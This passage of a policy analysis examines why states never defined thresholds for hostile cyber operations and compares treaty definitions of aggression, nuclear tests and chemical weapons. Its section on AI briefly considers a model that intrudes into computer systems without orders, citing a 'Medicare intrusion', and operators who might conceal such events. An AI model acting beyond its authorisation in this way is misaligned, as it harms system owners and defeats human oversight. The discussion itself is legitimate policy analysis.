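The experts also disagreed about whether an operation that causes no injury or physical damage can be an armed attack. Some thought such harm was essential. Others looked at how serious the consequences were, whatever their kind, so a long power grid failure might qualify even if no equipment was damaged. Schmitt insisted on physical harm in 1999 but later dropped the requirement.

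The experts also considered a market crash caused by an operation against a major international stock exchange. Some were not convinced that financial loss alone is the kind of damage that permits self-defence, while others thought a crash would be catastrophic enough. The four-day closure in Belmora is milder, so even some of those who would call a crash an armed attack might not call the closure one.

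The experts did agree that several small operations can count as one armed attack if they are related, come from the same attacker or from attackers acting together, and jointly reach the required scale and effects. France (2019) and Singapore (2021) take the same view. NATO's leaders declared in 2023 that a "cumulative set of malicious cyber activities" could lead them to invoke collective defence. Counting incidents together prevents Arvia from staying below the threshold by stopping the exchange for just one day each month. However, whether the threshold is reached then depends on which incidents Belmora groups together, and the experts asked for convincing evidence that the incidents are linked.

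Governments disagree more than the experts did about when a state may act in self-defence. The experts agreed that a state may defend itself against an imminent armed attack. Most of them considered an attack imminent if waiting would cost the victim its last chance to defend itself effectively, even if the attack was still some time away. Australia defends this view by arguing that a devastating cyber operation could begin "in a split-second". In 2024, the African Union's members called self-defence before an attack controversial and preferred to keep exceptions to the ban on force narrow.

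Most of the experts also thought that a group with no state behind it could commit an armed attack. Brazil rejects this for cyber operations because attribution is so difficult that other states might be unable to check whether a self-defence claim was abusive. Italy (2021) accepts that non-state actors can carry out armed attacks by cyber means.

### Remote intrusion and the sovereignty dispute

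The Tallinn Manual experts treated sovereignty as a rule that a state can break. Under Rule 4, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The experts agreed that an agent violates sovereignty by entering another country and infecting a computer there with a USB stick. A majority thought this was also true of an agent who is physically present but only spying.

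The experts found it harder to agree on operations run from abroad. Most accepted that causing physical damage from a distance violates sovereignty. They also agreed that disabling equipment sometimes does, but didn't settle how badly it has to fail. They reached no agreement on anything less, such as copying files or leaving a hidden way back into a network. As an exception, they held that interfering with functions that belong to government, such as holding elections, collecting taxes or delivering social services, can violate sovereignty even if nothing breaks.

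Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, objected to the whole approach in 2017, arguing that sovereignty is a principle from which states derived rules such as the bans on force and intervention, but that a state cannot break it separately. Jensen's own view is that states can adjust how sovereignty applies to cyberspace. He points out that sovereignty works differently on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and that governments punish foreign spies under national law without treating espionage in itself as a breach of sovereignty.

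Governments have since taken positions across the same range. In 2018 the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said that he could not derive a specific rule for cyber operations from the general principle of sovereignty, and the United Kingdom repeated this position in 2021. The US Defense Department's general counsel, Paul Ney, argued in 2020 that there was too little state practice to show a general ban on cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent. The Netherlands said in 2019 that sovereignty is a rule but that its exact boundaries are unsettled. France said the same year that a state's unauthorised penetration of French systems can itself be a breach of sovereignty. The African Union's members went furthest in 2024, saying that unauthorised access by a state is unlawful regardless of how much harm it causes.

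If Arvia's officers had entered the exchange's network from their own offices and only copied its records, the African Union's members would therefore call the entry unlawful, and Belmora could take countermeasures on that basis. On the British view, the officers would have broken no international rule unless the entry also amounted to another violation, such as coercive intervention. The desire of states with strong cyber forces to use them freely can explain only part of this split, because France has such forces and still takes the strict view.

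### The governments' answers on force

*The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, had published national positions on how international law applies in cyberspace by October 2026. The African Union's 55 members also have a common position, dated January 2024, and the European Union and its members issued a joint declaration in November 2024. The number keeps growing. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea released positions in the weeks before the last session of the UN working group in July 2025.

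Most governments that discuss the threshold in detail accept some version of the scale and effects test. They differ on operations that cause no physical damage, as six European positions show.

| Government | Could an operation without physical damage be a use of force? | Could it be an armed attack? |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Yes, depending on its origin, depth of intrusion, effects and target | Yes, including for considerable economic damage |
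| Netherlands (2019) | Cannot be ruled out if the financial or economic impact is very serious | No international consensus |
| Finland (2020) | Only if its impact resembles that of force | No: death, injury or substantial material damage is necessary, though the collapse of a financial system deserves more thought |
| Norway (2021) | Yes, for example sabotage of the banking system that destabilises the economy | Possibly, if it severely disables critical infrastructure |
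| Italy (2021) | Controversial, but arguable where essential services stop | Yes, if it disrupts critical infrastructure on a comparable scale |
| Ireland (2023) | Yes, if critical infrastructure is significantly impaired | Yes, if the impact matches that of a conventional armed assault |

France sets the lowest threshold for economic harm. It is the only government Schmitt and Pakkam found that states unambiguously that economic damage alone can justify self-defence, although officials in several countries had told one of them that they share the concern. France also lists financing people who carry out cyberattacks against it as a possible use of force. That is hard to reconcile with the Nicaragua judgment, which held that funding the rebels was not itself a use of force. Italy says that disrupting infrastructure can be an armed attack, yet it calls classifying such disruption as a use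 of force controversial. This is inconsistent, because any armed attack is also a use of force.

These answers reflect different views of what the UN Charter is for. Ireland observes that treaties should be read in light of their purpose, and that a heavily digitised country can suffer as much from a failed network as from a physical strike. Finland sees the Charter's purpose as preventing armed conflict from escalating, which is a reason to define armed attack narrowly. Both arguments are sound but incomplete. Widening the definition of force protects countries that depend on computers, but every extension of armed attack also creates another situation in which a state may lawfully respond to a cyber operation with missiles.

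In 2021 the United Kingdom stated that a cyber operation may be an armed attack if its scale and effects are equivalent to those of an attack by physical means. It deals with much non-violent harm under the ban on intervention. In 2022 Suella Braverman, then Attorney General, said that disrupting a government's ability to conduct monetary policy could be an unlawful intervention. Under that approach, Belmora might have a right to countermeasures if the closure of the exchange was coercive, whether or not it counted as force.

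The United States does not separate a use of force from an armed attack, so the choice of category has larger consequences for it. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, no other government has publicly taken that position on cyber operations. If American lawyers called the closure of Belmora's exchange a use of force, they would also accept that Belmora may defend itself by force. A government that keeps the two thresholds apart can call more operations uses of force with less risk of justifying an armed response. In 2021 the United States gave death, injury and significant destruction as examples of effects that would qualify, though it also accepts that other factors matter.

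Russia has focused on securing a convention. During the second OEWG, it argued that the technical features of ICTs leave gaps in existing law, and in 2023 it submitted a concept for the treaty, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela as co-sponsors. Canada and Switzerland replied that cyberspace is not too unusual for existing rules to handle, as Gronke and Steinbrecher recount.

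China accepts "in theory" that the UN Charter's principles, including the ban on force, apply in cyberspace, according to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project. In 2021, China published a paper on sovereignty in cyberspace but told the UN's Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) that specific questions about how the law applies were still unresolved.

The African Union's members also judge a cyber operation by comparing its scale and effects with those of conventional violence. They want governments to decide case by case and, unlike the United States, they allow self-defence only against the gravest uses of force. The EU declared in 2024 that international law, including the UN Charter and humanitarian law, fully applies to cyberspace, but its members' national positions differ as widely as those of France and Finland.

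The legal weight of these documents is uncertain. Schmitt and Pakkam treat them as *opinio juris*, a state's view of what the law requires and one of the two elements of customary law. Kubo Mačák of the University of Exeter, whose research is reported in Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* (2026), agrees that they can help to interpret treaties and identify custom but finds their precise weight unclear. He urges governments to state what legal weight they intend their positions to have.

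### Is the Manual a Western document?

Critics of the first edition objected that a NATO-accredited centre had sponsored it and that its authors came mainly from Western countries. The organisers responded by choosing a broader second group, with members from Belarus, China, Japan and Thailand. The Dutch foreign ministry also invited governments to The Hague for three two-day meetings to comment on the drafts. Delegations from more than 50 states and international organisations took part, and Jensen notes that they included all five permanent members of the Security Council. The comments often led the experts to refine the text.

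This answers the criticism better for sovereignty than for force. Schmitt and Pakkam write that the second group adopted the earlier rules on force without substantive change. But according to the 2017 introduction, those rules represent the views of the first group, not those of the experts who joined for the second edition. On that account, Rule 69 does not represent the views of the Chinese and Belarusian members. Governments also did not endorse the text by commenting on it in The Hague.

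The Tallinn Manual's central test comes from a judgment of the UN's International Court of Justice, in a case that the United States lost to Nicaragua. Governments outside the West have since adopted the test, most notably the 55 members of the African Union, and Costa Rica compares cyber operations with conventional weapons in much the same way. In 2024, Schmitt and Pakkam wrote that no state had objected to the approach. A year later, Russia, Cuba and Iran wanted it out of the UN report, which shows at least that they did not want it to become agreed language.

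The critics still have some support. Most of the 37 states with published positions are in the global north, so the apparent agreement on scale and effects leaves out many governments that have not stated individual positions. Schmitt, who devised the original factors and directed both editions, is also one of the main writers documenting their success, although readers can check the official statements he quotes.

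### The third edition

The CCDCOE began a planned five-year project in 2021 to produce a third edition of the Tallinn Manual. It asked experts around the world to suggest how the rules and commentary should change "in the light of emerging State practice". According to the University of Reading, Schmitt is again the director, this time as one of several general editors. Work was continuing in June 2025, when two lawyers contributed material on the peaceful settlement of disputes (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual*, 2025). The 2017 edition is still the latest in print.

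The Manual's new authors will have far more official statements to work with than their predecessors had, but many of those statements are not independent evidence because they draw on the Manual itself. Germany cites the Manual for its threshold of force, and Denmark recommends the Manual's factors as useful reference points. The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024) explains that the government consulted the Manual, other academic projects and the Red Cross. If the experts revise their rules to match what governments say, some of the agreement they find will reflect the Manual's earlier influence on those governments.

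## Why did states leave hostile cyber acts undefined?

By 2025 governments had a ready definition, the scale and effects test. It appeared in the Tallinn Manual, in many national positions and, briefly, in the UN's draft report, but the UN talks never adopted it. Diplomats, advisers and lawyers who followed the talks give six main explanations, and many of them blame governments other than their own.

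### Fear of licensing retaliation

In 2017, Cuba's expert warned that the draft report would legitimise military action by states claiming to be victims. Russia and China had the same worry about the United States, according to an analysis in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication. They expected American officials to cite any UN endorsement of self-defence and countermeasures to justify retaliation. The analysis traces their distrust to the 1990s intervention in Serbia and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 2015, a Chinese negotiator remarked that the United States does whatever it wants and then calls it self-defence. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, describes similar arguments in Chinese legal commentary.

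Some objectors also had a more principled reason. Andrei Krutskikh, Russia's cyber envoy, said in 2015 that the aim was "not to legalize or regulate conflicts in cyberspace" but to prevent them (quoted in Interfax, *UN report calls for avoiding military-political use of information technologies*, 2015). China has argued similarly. Tikk and Kerttunen explain in *Parabasis* (2018) that China reads Article 2(4) of the Charter as a complete ban on cyberattacks between states, and thinks that mentioning self-defence would signal that cyber conflict is legitimate. Tikk had advised Estonia's experts in the GGEs, and Kerttunen had advised Finland's.

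Fear of retaliation explains who objected in 2017, and to which paragraph. But leaving the threshold undefined gives these states little protection. Article 51 of the Charter applies whatever a UN group writes, and The Cipher Brief's analysis notes that the United States does not need the group's agreement to invoke it. Without an agreed threshold, American officials would decide for themselves whether an operation was an armed attack. A government that fears American military retaliation should therefore want a high and exact threshold, such as a minimum number of deaths, but Cuba's expert did not ask for one. His best defence is that states could quote any agreed text to make their actions look respectable, and that the strongest states would largely decide what the text meant.

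Fear of a forceful response explains less well why states left lesser acts undefined, because no state may lawfully respond with force to a mere breach of sovereignty. Cuba, however, also objected to sanctions.

### Freedom to spy and operate

Meyer writes in *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* that about forty states have set up cyber units in their armed forces, and that most of these units are probably capable of offensive operations. Governments run such operations covertly and rarely admit to them. A precise definition could turn some of these routine operations into breaches of international law.

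Each side in the UN talks has accused the other of wanting to avoid limits on its own cyber operations. Markoff, the American expert, said those who objected in 2017 wanted to act in cyberspace without limits. Tikk and Kerttunen, who had worked for two European delegations, thought the Western reading of the law was "tainted by the evident operational interests" of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. They added that a clear rule of sovereignty could interfere with Western investment in espionage and low-intensity cyber operations.

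RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* describes a similar exchange in the second OEWG in February 2025. The American delegation condemned China for "pre-positioning" itself in critical infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them later. China asked the United States to assure the world that it had never done the same.

The evidence for this motive is indirect, because no government says it wants a vague rule so that it can break into other countries' networks. But the United Kingdom's positions fit the explanation well. In 2025 it supported the scale and effects sentence, which would have put the threshold for force far above ordinary espionage. It also denies that sovereignty is a separate rule, and such a rule could make much smaller intrusions unlawful. The Netherlands and France fit less well, because both have accepted that sovereignty is a rule.

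States can restrict espionage when they find a distinction that suits them. Henriksen (2019), in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process*, notes that the United States has resisted new legal limits on its cyber capabilities but worked hard for a norm against the theft of commercial secrets, to which its companies were especially vulnerable. Presidents Obama and Xi agreed on such a norm in September 2015. It distinguished commercial theft from other spying by its purpose, and left both governments free to keep spying on each other for national security.

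### Weak attribution

Krutskikh also insisted in 2015 that states must prove their accusations. In a statement published by its Foreign Ministry, Cuba similarly objected to punitive action over "unverified" uses of ICTs. Few countries can match the American ability to trace an attack. The Cipher Brief's analysis says that some governments won't accept American assertions without proof, while the United States and the United Kingdom are reluctant to reveal the intelligence behind them. If only a few states can identify attackers, a right to respond is much more useful to them than to other states.

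Schmitt and Liis Vihul, his co-editor on the Tallinn Manual's second edition, reject this argument in Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017). They say it confuses the difficulty of establishing facts with the content of the law. A state acting in self-defence must judge the evidence as a reasonable state would, and the standard for countermeasures is stricter. They concede that states such as Cuba may be less able to use either right because they lack the technical means, but say this does not affect whether the rights exist.

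A rule can be clear even when culprits are hard to find, as the 24-hour rule on hospitals is. That difficulty is therefore a poor reason to leave the act undefined, though it is a good reason to be cautious about permitting a response. Governments have also become more willing to accuse one another publicly, and France and the Czech Republic have both cited the UN norms when doing so. But these accusations did not bring states any closer to an agreed threshold in 2025.

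### A new treaty or existing law

Russia brought the subject to the UN in 1998 and has wanted a treaty for most of the time since. It argued that existing law had "virtually no means of regulating" information weapons. In 1999 the United States replied that it was too early to write general principles. It later called a convention on military uses "completely unnecessary" because the law of armed conflict already covered them. The United Kingdom took the same view and added that a treaty might restrict the free flow of information.

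The two camps also disagreed about what to protect. Western governments speak of "cyber security", which mostly concerns computers, networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which can include protecting a society from what people read. Together with four Central Asian states, they have circulated a code of conduct at the UN under which states would not use networks to interfere in other states' affairs or undermine their "political, economic and social stability". That wording could arguably cover a foreign newspaper's investigation of a president's finances. The United Kingdom does not accept the term "information security" when it is used to mean that information itself is a threat, because governments could use it to justify censorship.

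This disagreement affects almost every part of a definition. Suppose Arvia secretly pays for thousands of false news stories in Belmora but never enters a Belmoran computer. Under the code, Arvia has attacked Belmora's political stability. Under a definition limited to networks, Arvia has not carried out a cyberattack, although it may have broken the rule against intervention if the campaign was coercive.

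Both camps also had tactical reasons to leave the act undefined. If states could define a hostile act under existing law, Russia's case for a treaty would be weaker. Russia and Iran told the OEWG in March 2023 that accountability for peacetime attacks depends on a binding agreement (Global Partners Digital, *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born*, 2025). Western governments worried that admitting a gap in the law would help Russia. Tikk and Kerttunen argue that the experts of 2015 put the law and the voluntary norms in separate sections partly so that a disagreement about the law would not look like an argument for a treaty. The same worry was behind Western opposition to the thematic group on law in 2025.

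The split isn't simply between democracies and authoritarian states. In 2017 Brazil suggested a new legal framework to ban the offensive first use of cyber operations and the deliberate insertion of vulnerabilities into supply chains, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review*. Talita Dias argues in RUSI's collection that states don't have to choose between a treaty and existing law, since they could clarify the present rules and add new ones where they find gaps.

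### The consensus rule

Consensus at the UN almost always means unanimity, so a single state can block a text that every other state supports. The Stimson Center (2025), a research institute in Washington, explains that this also links unrelated subjects, because delegates treat nothing as agreed until everything is. A voluntary checklist for putting the 11 norms into practice had wide support among states and would have created no legal duty. It was still left out of the 2025 report, probably as part of a compromise over wording on new norms.

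The rule also encourages vague drafting. Smaller countries asked for greater precision in the 2017 text, but The Cipher Brief's analysis calls precision "the enemy of agreement". The 2021 experts did reach consensus, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the results of the UN Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) welcomed their report for taking account of Russia's approach, including the possibility of binding norms. Governments that wanted no treaty could accept the same report because mentioning that possibility did not commit them to one.

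The need for consensus explains why a few objections were enough, but not why any state objected. In 2025 a majority vote might have kept the scale and effects sentence, but Russia, Cuba and Iran would still have rejected it. That would have limited its value, because an agreed threshold is most useful between governments that distrust each other. Delerue also warns in *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that seeking the broadest possible agreement may leave a text with no significant content.

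Delerue proposed giving the legal questions to the International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 lawyers who serve in a personal capacity. Governments would comment on successive drafts, and the General Assembly would decide whether to adopt the result. The process would give the lawyers some distance from diplomatic bargaining, but it could take decades, since the commission worked for more than thirty years on its articles on state responsibility.

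### Was the law already clear?

Schmitt and Vihul mainly argue in Just Security that the disputed points of 2017 were easy and that the objectors objected for political reasons. The International Court of Justice had already said that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". Cuba, Russia and China had all joined a treaty that requires them to check whether new weapons comply with humanitarian law. None of the objectors had offered a plausible legal reason why countermeasures should be unavailable in cyberspace.

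Their case is strong on whether these bodies of law apply, but it does not explain the missing definition, because they accept that the threshold for an armed attack "remains unsettled in the cyber context". CCDCOE's *Back to Square One* reports that the American delegation wanted to discuss the grey areas of the law, while China, Cuba and Russia signalled that it was too early to do so. Even the governments that wanted to confirm the right of self-defence disagreed about the threshold for using it.

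"Political" covers several motives. Schmitt and Vihul suggest that the objectors may have wanted to stop the West from dictating the rules or to deny it a legal justification for responding to their operations, or that their objections may simply have reflected bad relations elsewhere. The second motive combines fear of retaliation with a desire for freedom to operate. Henriksen thinks that strategy and ideology shaped the talks at least as much as law did, which made the breakdown fairly predictable.

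Delegates may also have seen little urgency. Tikk and Kerttunen point out that by 2018 the Security Council had never examined cyber security as a threat to international peace, and Henriksen notes that as of November 2018 nobody was known to have died in a cyberattack. Governments had few real cases to test a definition against.

### The value and cost of ambiguity

A government may also prefer a vague threshold because it expects vagueness to deter attackers. Suppose Belmora announces that it will treat any cyber operation that closes its hospitals for more than 24 hours as an armed attack. Arvia's planners now know that a 23-hour closure is unlikely to provoke a military response. Without the announcement they would have to guess, and cautious planners would stop much earlier. The announcement also puts pressure on Belmora to respond, because other governments will doubt its next warning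 if Arvia closes the hospitals for 25 hours and Belmora does nothing.

A threshold based on physical harm would exclude many serious cyber operations. *The UN GGE is dead*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, uses the 2013 Tallinn Manual's definition of a cyberattack, which requires injury, death, damage or destruction. Lawyers wrote that definition for operations during armed conflict. Applied more widely, it would exclude the 2007 operations against Estonia, the theft of 21.5 million people's records from the US government's personnel office, and the hacking of the Democratic Party before the 2016 American election. A government that published only this threshold might seem to tolerate all three.

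Staying vague also lets a government wait to see how the technology develops before committing itself. Henriksen sees an element of this "fence sitting" in China's approach. According to The Cipher Brief's analysis, Chinese officials have privately said they were reluctant to commit to a position on how the law applies while their cyber capabilities lagged behind those of the United States.

The UK government argued the opposite in its 2021 position, saying that the clearer the boundaries of lawful behaviour are, "the lower the risk of miscalculation". Planners who have to guess where the threshold lies may guess too high. Arvia might think a two-day hospital closure is a tolerable warning, while Belmora sees it as the start of a war. Tikk and Kerttunen add that states have cynically exploited vague law, and that some victims have chosen not to invoke international law at all.

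Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can count the operations that planners abandoned out of uncertainty. But ambiguity probably helps strong states more than weak ones. Arvia has to worry about an unclear threshold only if Belmora's response could hurt it. Vagueness is also useful only for some kinds of threshold. A government can define exactly what is unlawful and still keep its response uncertain. A vague notification trigger has no benefit, because it leaves officials unsure when to give notice.

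### Did the talks really stall?

Some of those who followed the talks do not consider them a failure. Egan (2016) recalls in *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace* that in 2012 his predecessor as the American government's legal adviser had to begin a speech by asking whether international law applies in cyberspace at all. Four years later, Egan could report significant progress. Delerue regards the 2017 breakdown as a normal part of making rules, and notes that Cuba and Russia reaffirmed that international law applies even as they rejected the disputed paragraph.

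Henriksen expected the 2017 breakdown to halt serious global efforts for the foreseeable future and regional agreements to replace them. Instead, UN members agreed on two reports in 2021 and a permanent forum in 2025. The discussions also drew more states and became more specific. *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026) counts 77 states speaking at the second OEWG's first session and 88 at its last, with a notable increase among African states. After criminals crippled Costa Rican ministries with ransomware in 2022, states added ransomware to the group's 2023 report as a threat to international peace and security. RUSI's contributors value such additions because diplomats can cite agreed wording in later negotiations. Dias considers the published national positions the group's main legacy on law.

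Little of this progress concerns the threshold. The national positions record disagreements without resolving them. States can now criticise an operation in shared language, but they have no agreed way to decide whether it was a use of force. Meyer also points out that the UN has no mechanism for enforcing the norms. Canada's government has said that hackers linked to the Chinese state compromised at least 20 networks associated with its agencies and departments over four years, during which China formally supported the norms.

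### Which causes carry over to AI?

States would also fear retaliation under any AI agreement whose definitions permit countermeasures or force, but they might not be the same states as in the cyber talks. In those talks, the United States wanted the right to respond spelled out. If the prohibited act were an intrusion by an AI model, governments whose companies build the most capable models, including the United States and China, would face more of the accusations. Both countries might then prefer a high threshold or none. A duty to report incidents would worry them less, because a report need not accuse anyone.

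The consensus rule would have the same effect in UN talks on AI as it had in the cyber talks. A smaller group could avoid the rule. The Cipher Brief's analysis proposed such a group for cyber norms in 2017, starting with perhaps a dozen like-minded countries. A similar group for AI could cover much of the industry because relatively few countries host leading developers, but without China it would leave out some of the most important developers.

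The dispute over whether to write a new treaty or rely on existing law should matter less when a model enters a computer system without orders. Neither camp has spent twenty years defending a position on such events, and they have little to do with Russia's concern about information content. The dispute would probably return if negotiators tried to ban AI-generated propaganda, because they would again have to decide whether a false story can be an attack.

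Schmitt and Vihul's argument that the law was already clear would be much weaker if applied to AI. They could cite a court opinion and treaties that the objectors had joined. Lawyers have much less to cite when no person chose the act, so a delegate who asks for more time has a better case than Cuba's expert had in 2017.

The desire for freedom to operate is likely to become a bigger obstacle. Intelligence services will want room to use AI, and companies may resist precise rules to protect trade secrets, avoid liability or release products before their competitors do. Governments that hope to benefit from a company's success may then defend its interests in the negotiations.

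Acts by AI systems may be easier to attribute in one respect, because a company may have detailed records of what its model did, whereas an intelligence service hides its tracks. But a foreign government can use those records only if the company shares them, and they may not show that anyone decided to attack. A definition limited to intentional acts by states could therefore miss an event like the Medicare intrusion even if investigators could reconstruct every step.

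Ambiguity would also work differently for AI, because uncertainty about a foreign government's response cannot restrain a model that takes a step nobody planned. It can only influence the people who build and run the model. Some of them might add safeguards, while others might keep quiet about an intrusion because they don't know what would happen if they admitted it. A published limit is also risky, because a company could design its systems to stay just below it.

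## Which prohibited acts have states managed to define?

Rival governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War, have agreed on texts that describe other prohibited acts. The drafters usually found ways to write the rule without settling how serious an act had to be, and each of these had a drawback.

### Aggression: a list of acts and a political judge

The UN General Assembly approved its *Resolution on the Definition of Aggression* in 1974, seven years after setting up a committee to write the definition. Article 1 defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. This definition is hardly more precise than the Charter's own ban on force. Article 3 is more useful because it lists seven acts: invading or occupying another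 state, bombarding it, blockading its ports, attacking its forces, keeping troops there in breach of an agreement, letting a third state attack it from one's own territory, and sending armed bands to attack it.

The UN's 1974 Definition of Aggression does not specify how large an invasion must be or how long a blockade must last. Under Article 2, using armed force first, in breach of the Charter, is prima facie evidence of aggression, meaning it is enough to establish aggression unless other circumstances outweigh it. The Security Council may still decide there was no aggression, for instance because the act or its consequences were not grave enough.

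The UN Security Council has rarely if ever used the definition of aggression to identify an aggressor, according to *Definition of Aggression*, a history of the text in the UN's legal library. The Council's five permanent members each have a veto, so it was never likely to condemn one of them.

Delegates negotiating the UN's 1974 definition of aggression agreed on a clause about armed bands by limiting it to "sending" them. Earlier proposals had also covered organising and supporting them. In its 1986 Nicaragua ruling, the International Court of Justice relied on this clause to decide when the acts of irregular fighters amount to an armed attack, and it used the phrase "scale and effects" in the same passage. It held that supplying rebels with weapons was not an armed attack. The "scale and effects" test that governments failed to adopt in 2025 therefore comes from judges applying a definition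 with no fixed level of gravity.

In 2010 the members of the International Criminal Court copied the seven acts into the court's statute so that it could try leaders for aggression. Judges need some threshold to convict, so the members required a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter, which is also not a numerical threshold.

A list of prohibited acts also becomes outdated as new methods of attack appear. If Arvia's navy blocks Belmora's main port, it commits one of the seven acts. If Arvia's soldiers disable the port's cranes with malicious software, just as few ships can unload, but Belmora has to argue that the software falls under the item on bombardment, which also mentions the use of "any weapons".

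### Nuclear tests: a total ban on an undefined act

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoids setting a threshold by banning nuclear explosions of every size. Article I, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), covers "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, so a government cannot excuse one by blaming a private company.

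The negotiators never defined "nuclear explosion", which led to a dispute over hydronuclear experiments, which release small amounts of nuclear energy (Goldblat 1997). Governments took positions that suited their own laboratories. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Russia all wanted to keep some low-yield explosions. China feared that it lacked the technology for such experiments and wanted to ban any test "which releases nuclear energy". Indonesia wanted to ban all nuclear weapon testing, explosive or not.

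In 1995 the Pentagon was still urging the US government to seek permission for nuclear tests as powerful as 500 tons of conventional explosive. France gave up its demand for a threshold on 10 August and accepted wording proposed by Australia. The next day, according to the Acronym Institute, President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

Zero was easier to agree on than a small number because any number would have favoured the countries able to learn most from tests just below it. But zero yield still needs an interpretation. American officials take it to rule out any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. On that reading, a laboratory may compress plutonium with conventional explosives as long as no such reaction starts. The treaty does not include this interpretation. Very small underground explosions are also hard to detect from abroad. In 2019 the director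 of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied.

An exact threshold would not have ended such arguments. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. They then argued for years about how to measure yields, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1990.

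The 1996 treaty has not entered into force, because 44 listed states must all ratify it first. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Governments that stay out usually cite regional security or a rival that has not joined, so the missing definition is probably not the main reason.

### Chemical weapons: the purpose decides

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by what its owner intends to do with it, because a list of banned poisons would have been out of date as soon as a chemist invented a new one. A list would also have caused trouble for industry, since many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses.

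The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as all toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them, except those "intended for purposes not prohibited", as long as their types and quantities are consistent with such purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its effect on living processes, however it was made. The definition, published by the OPCW, which implements the convention, separately covers munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals as weapons.

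Suppose Arvia keeps chlorine at a waterworks. The chlorine is not a weapon, because treating water is a peaceful purpose. If inspectors find twenty times as much chlorine as the plant could use, the quantity is evidence of another purpose. If Arvia's army loads the same chlorine into shells, it becomes a weapon without any chemical change. The convention's lists of chemicals determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check, but the ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

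The wording about quantities makes the purpose test workable because inspectors can measure a government's stocks, whereas they cannot observe its intentions directly. Quantity would help much less with software, since a government needs only one copy of a malicious program and can easily make more.

The drafters still had to agree on which purposes to allow, including law enforcement. The convention bans riot control agents "as a method of warfare", so Arvia's police may use tear gas on a crowd at home, but its army may not use it against Belmora's soldiers. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments disagreed about whether the law enforcement exemption covered such drugs. The convention's members did not decide until 2021, when they voted, over Russia's opposition, that the exemption does not cover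 spraying them as an aerosol.

### Incidents at sea: manoeuvres that a captain can see

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and some of the ships collided. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. In *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, Smith explains that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement because they treated it as a practical matter and kept it away from political attention. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

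The officers listed prohibited manoeuvres instead of trying to define a hostile act. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, ships must not interfere with the other side's formations, simulate attacks on its ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. A captain blinded by a searchlight can report a breach without knowing whether the other crew meant to attack.

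The officers kept some vague terms. Surveillance ships must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ships they watch, but the agreement does not specify the distance. The two navies left such questions to regular meetings between their officers.

The approach spread and lasted. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*. American and Russian delegations celebrated the original agreement's fortieth anniversary together in 2012. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) predicted that the fiftieth would pass without celebration because Russia was at war in Ukraine.

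The resulting agreement was narrow. It allows navies to follow and spy on each other, and it doesn't cover a dangerous manoeuvre that nobody thought to name. The agreement also suited ships because both sides could see who had done what. Arvia and Belmora could likewise agree never to alter the settings of each other's hospital drug pumps, whatever the motive. Belmora would know when somebody had altered its pumps, but it would still have to find out who had done it.

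### Cybercrime: offences for private persons

The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024. Its offences are defined far more precisely than anything in the UN's voluntary cyber norms. The convention requires each party to criminalise certain acts under its own law, punish the people who commit them and hold companies liable for taking part. Governments on both sides of the dispute over force have signed it, including Russia, China, Cuba, Iran, Australia, France and the United Kingdom. They were able to sign because it does not forbid states to hack one another.

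Four offences against computers and data in the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) show that its drafters relied little on harm to define prohibited acts.

| Offence | What the person does | Intent | How serious it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal access | Enters all or part of a computer system without right | Intentional; a country may also require dishonest intent | No minimum |
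| Interference with data | Damages, deletes, alters or suppresses data without right | Intentional | No minimum, but a country may require "serious harm" |
| Interference with a system | Hinders a system by tampering with data without right | Intentional | The hindering must be "serious" |
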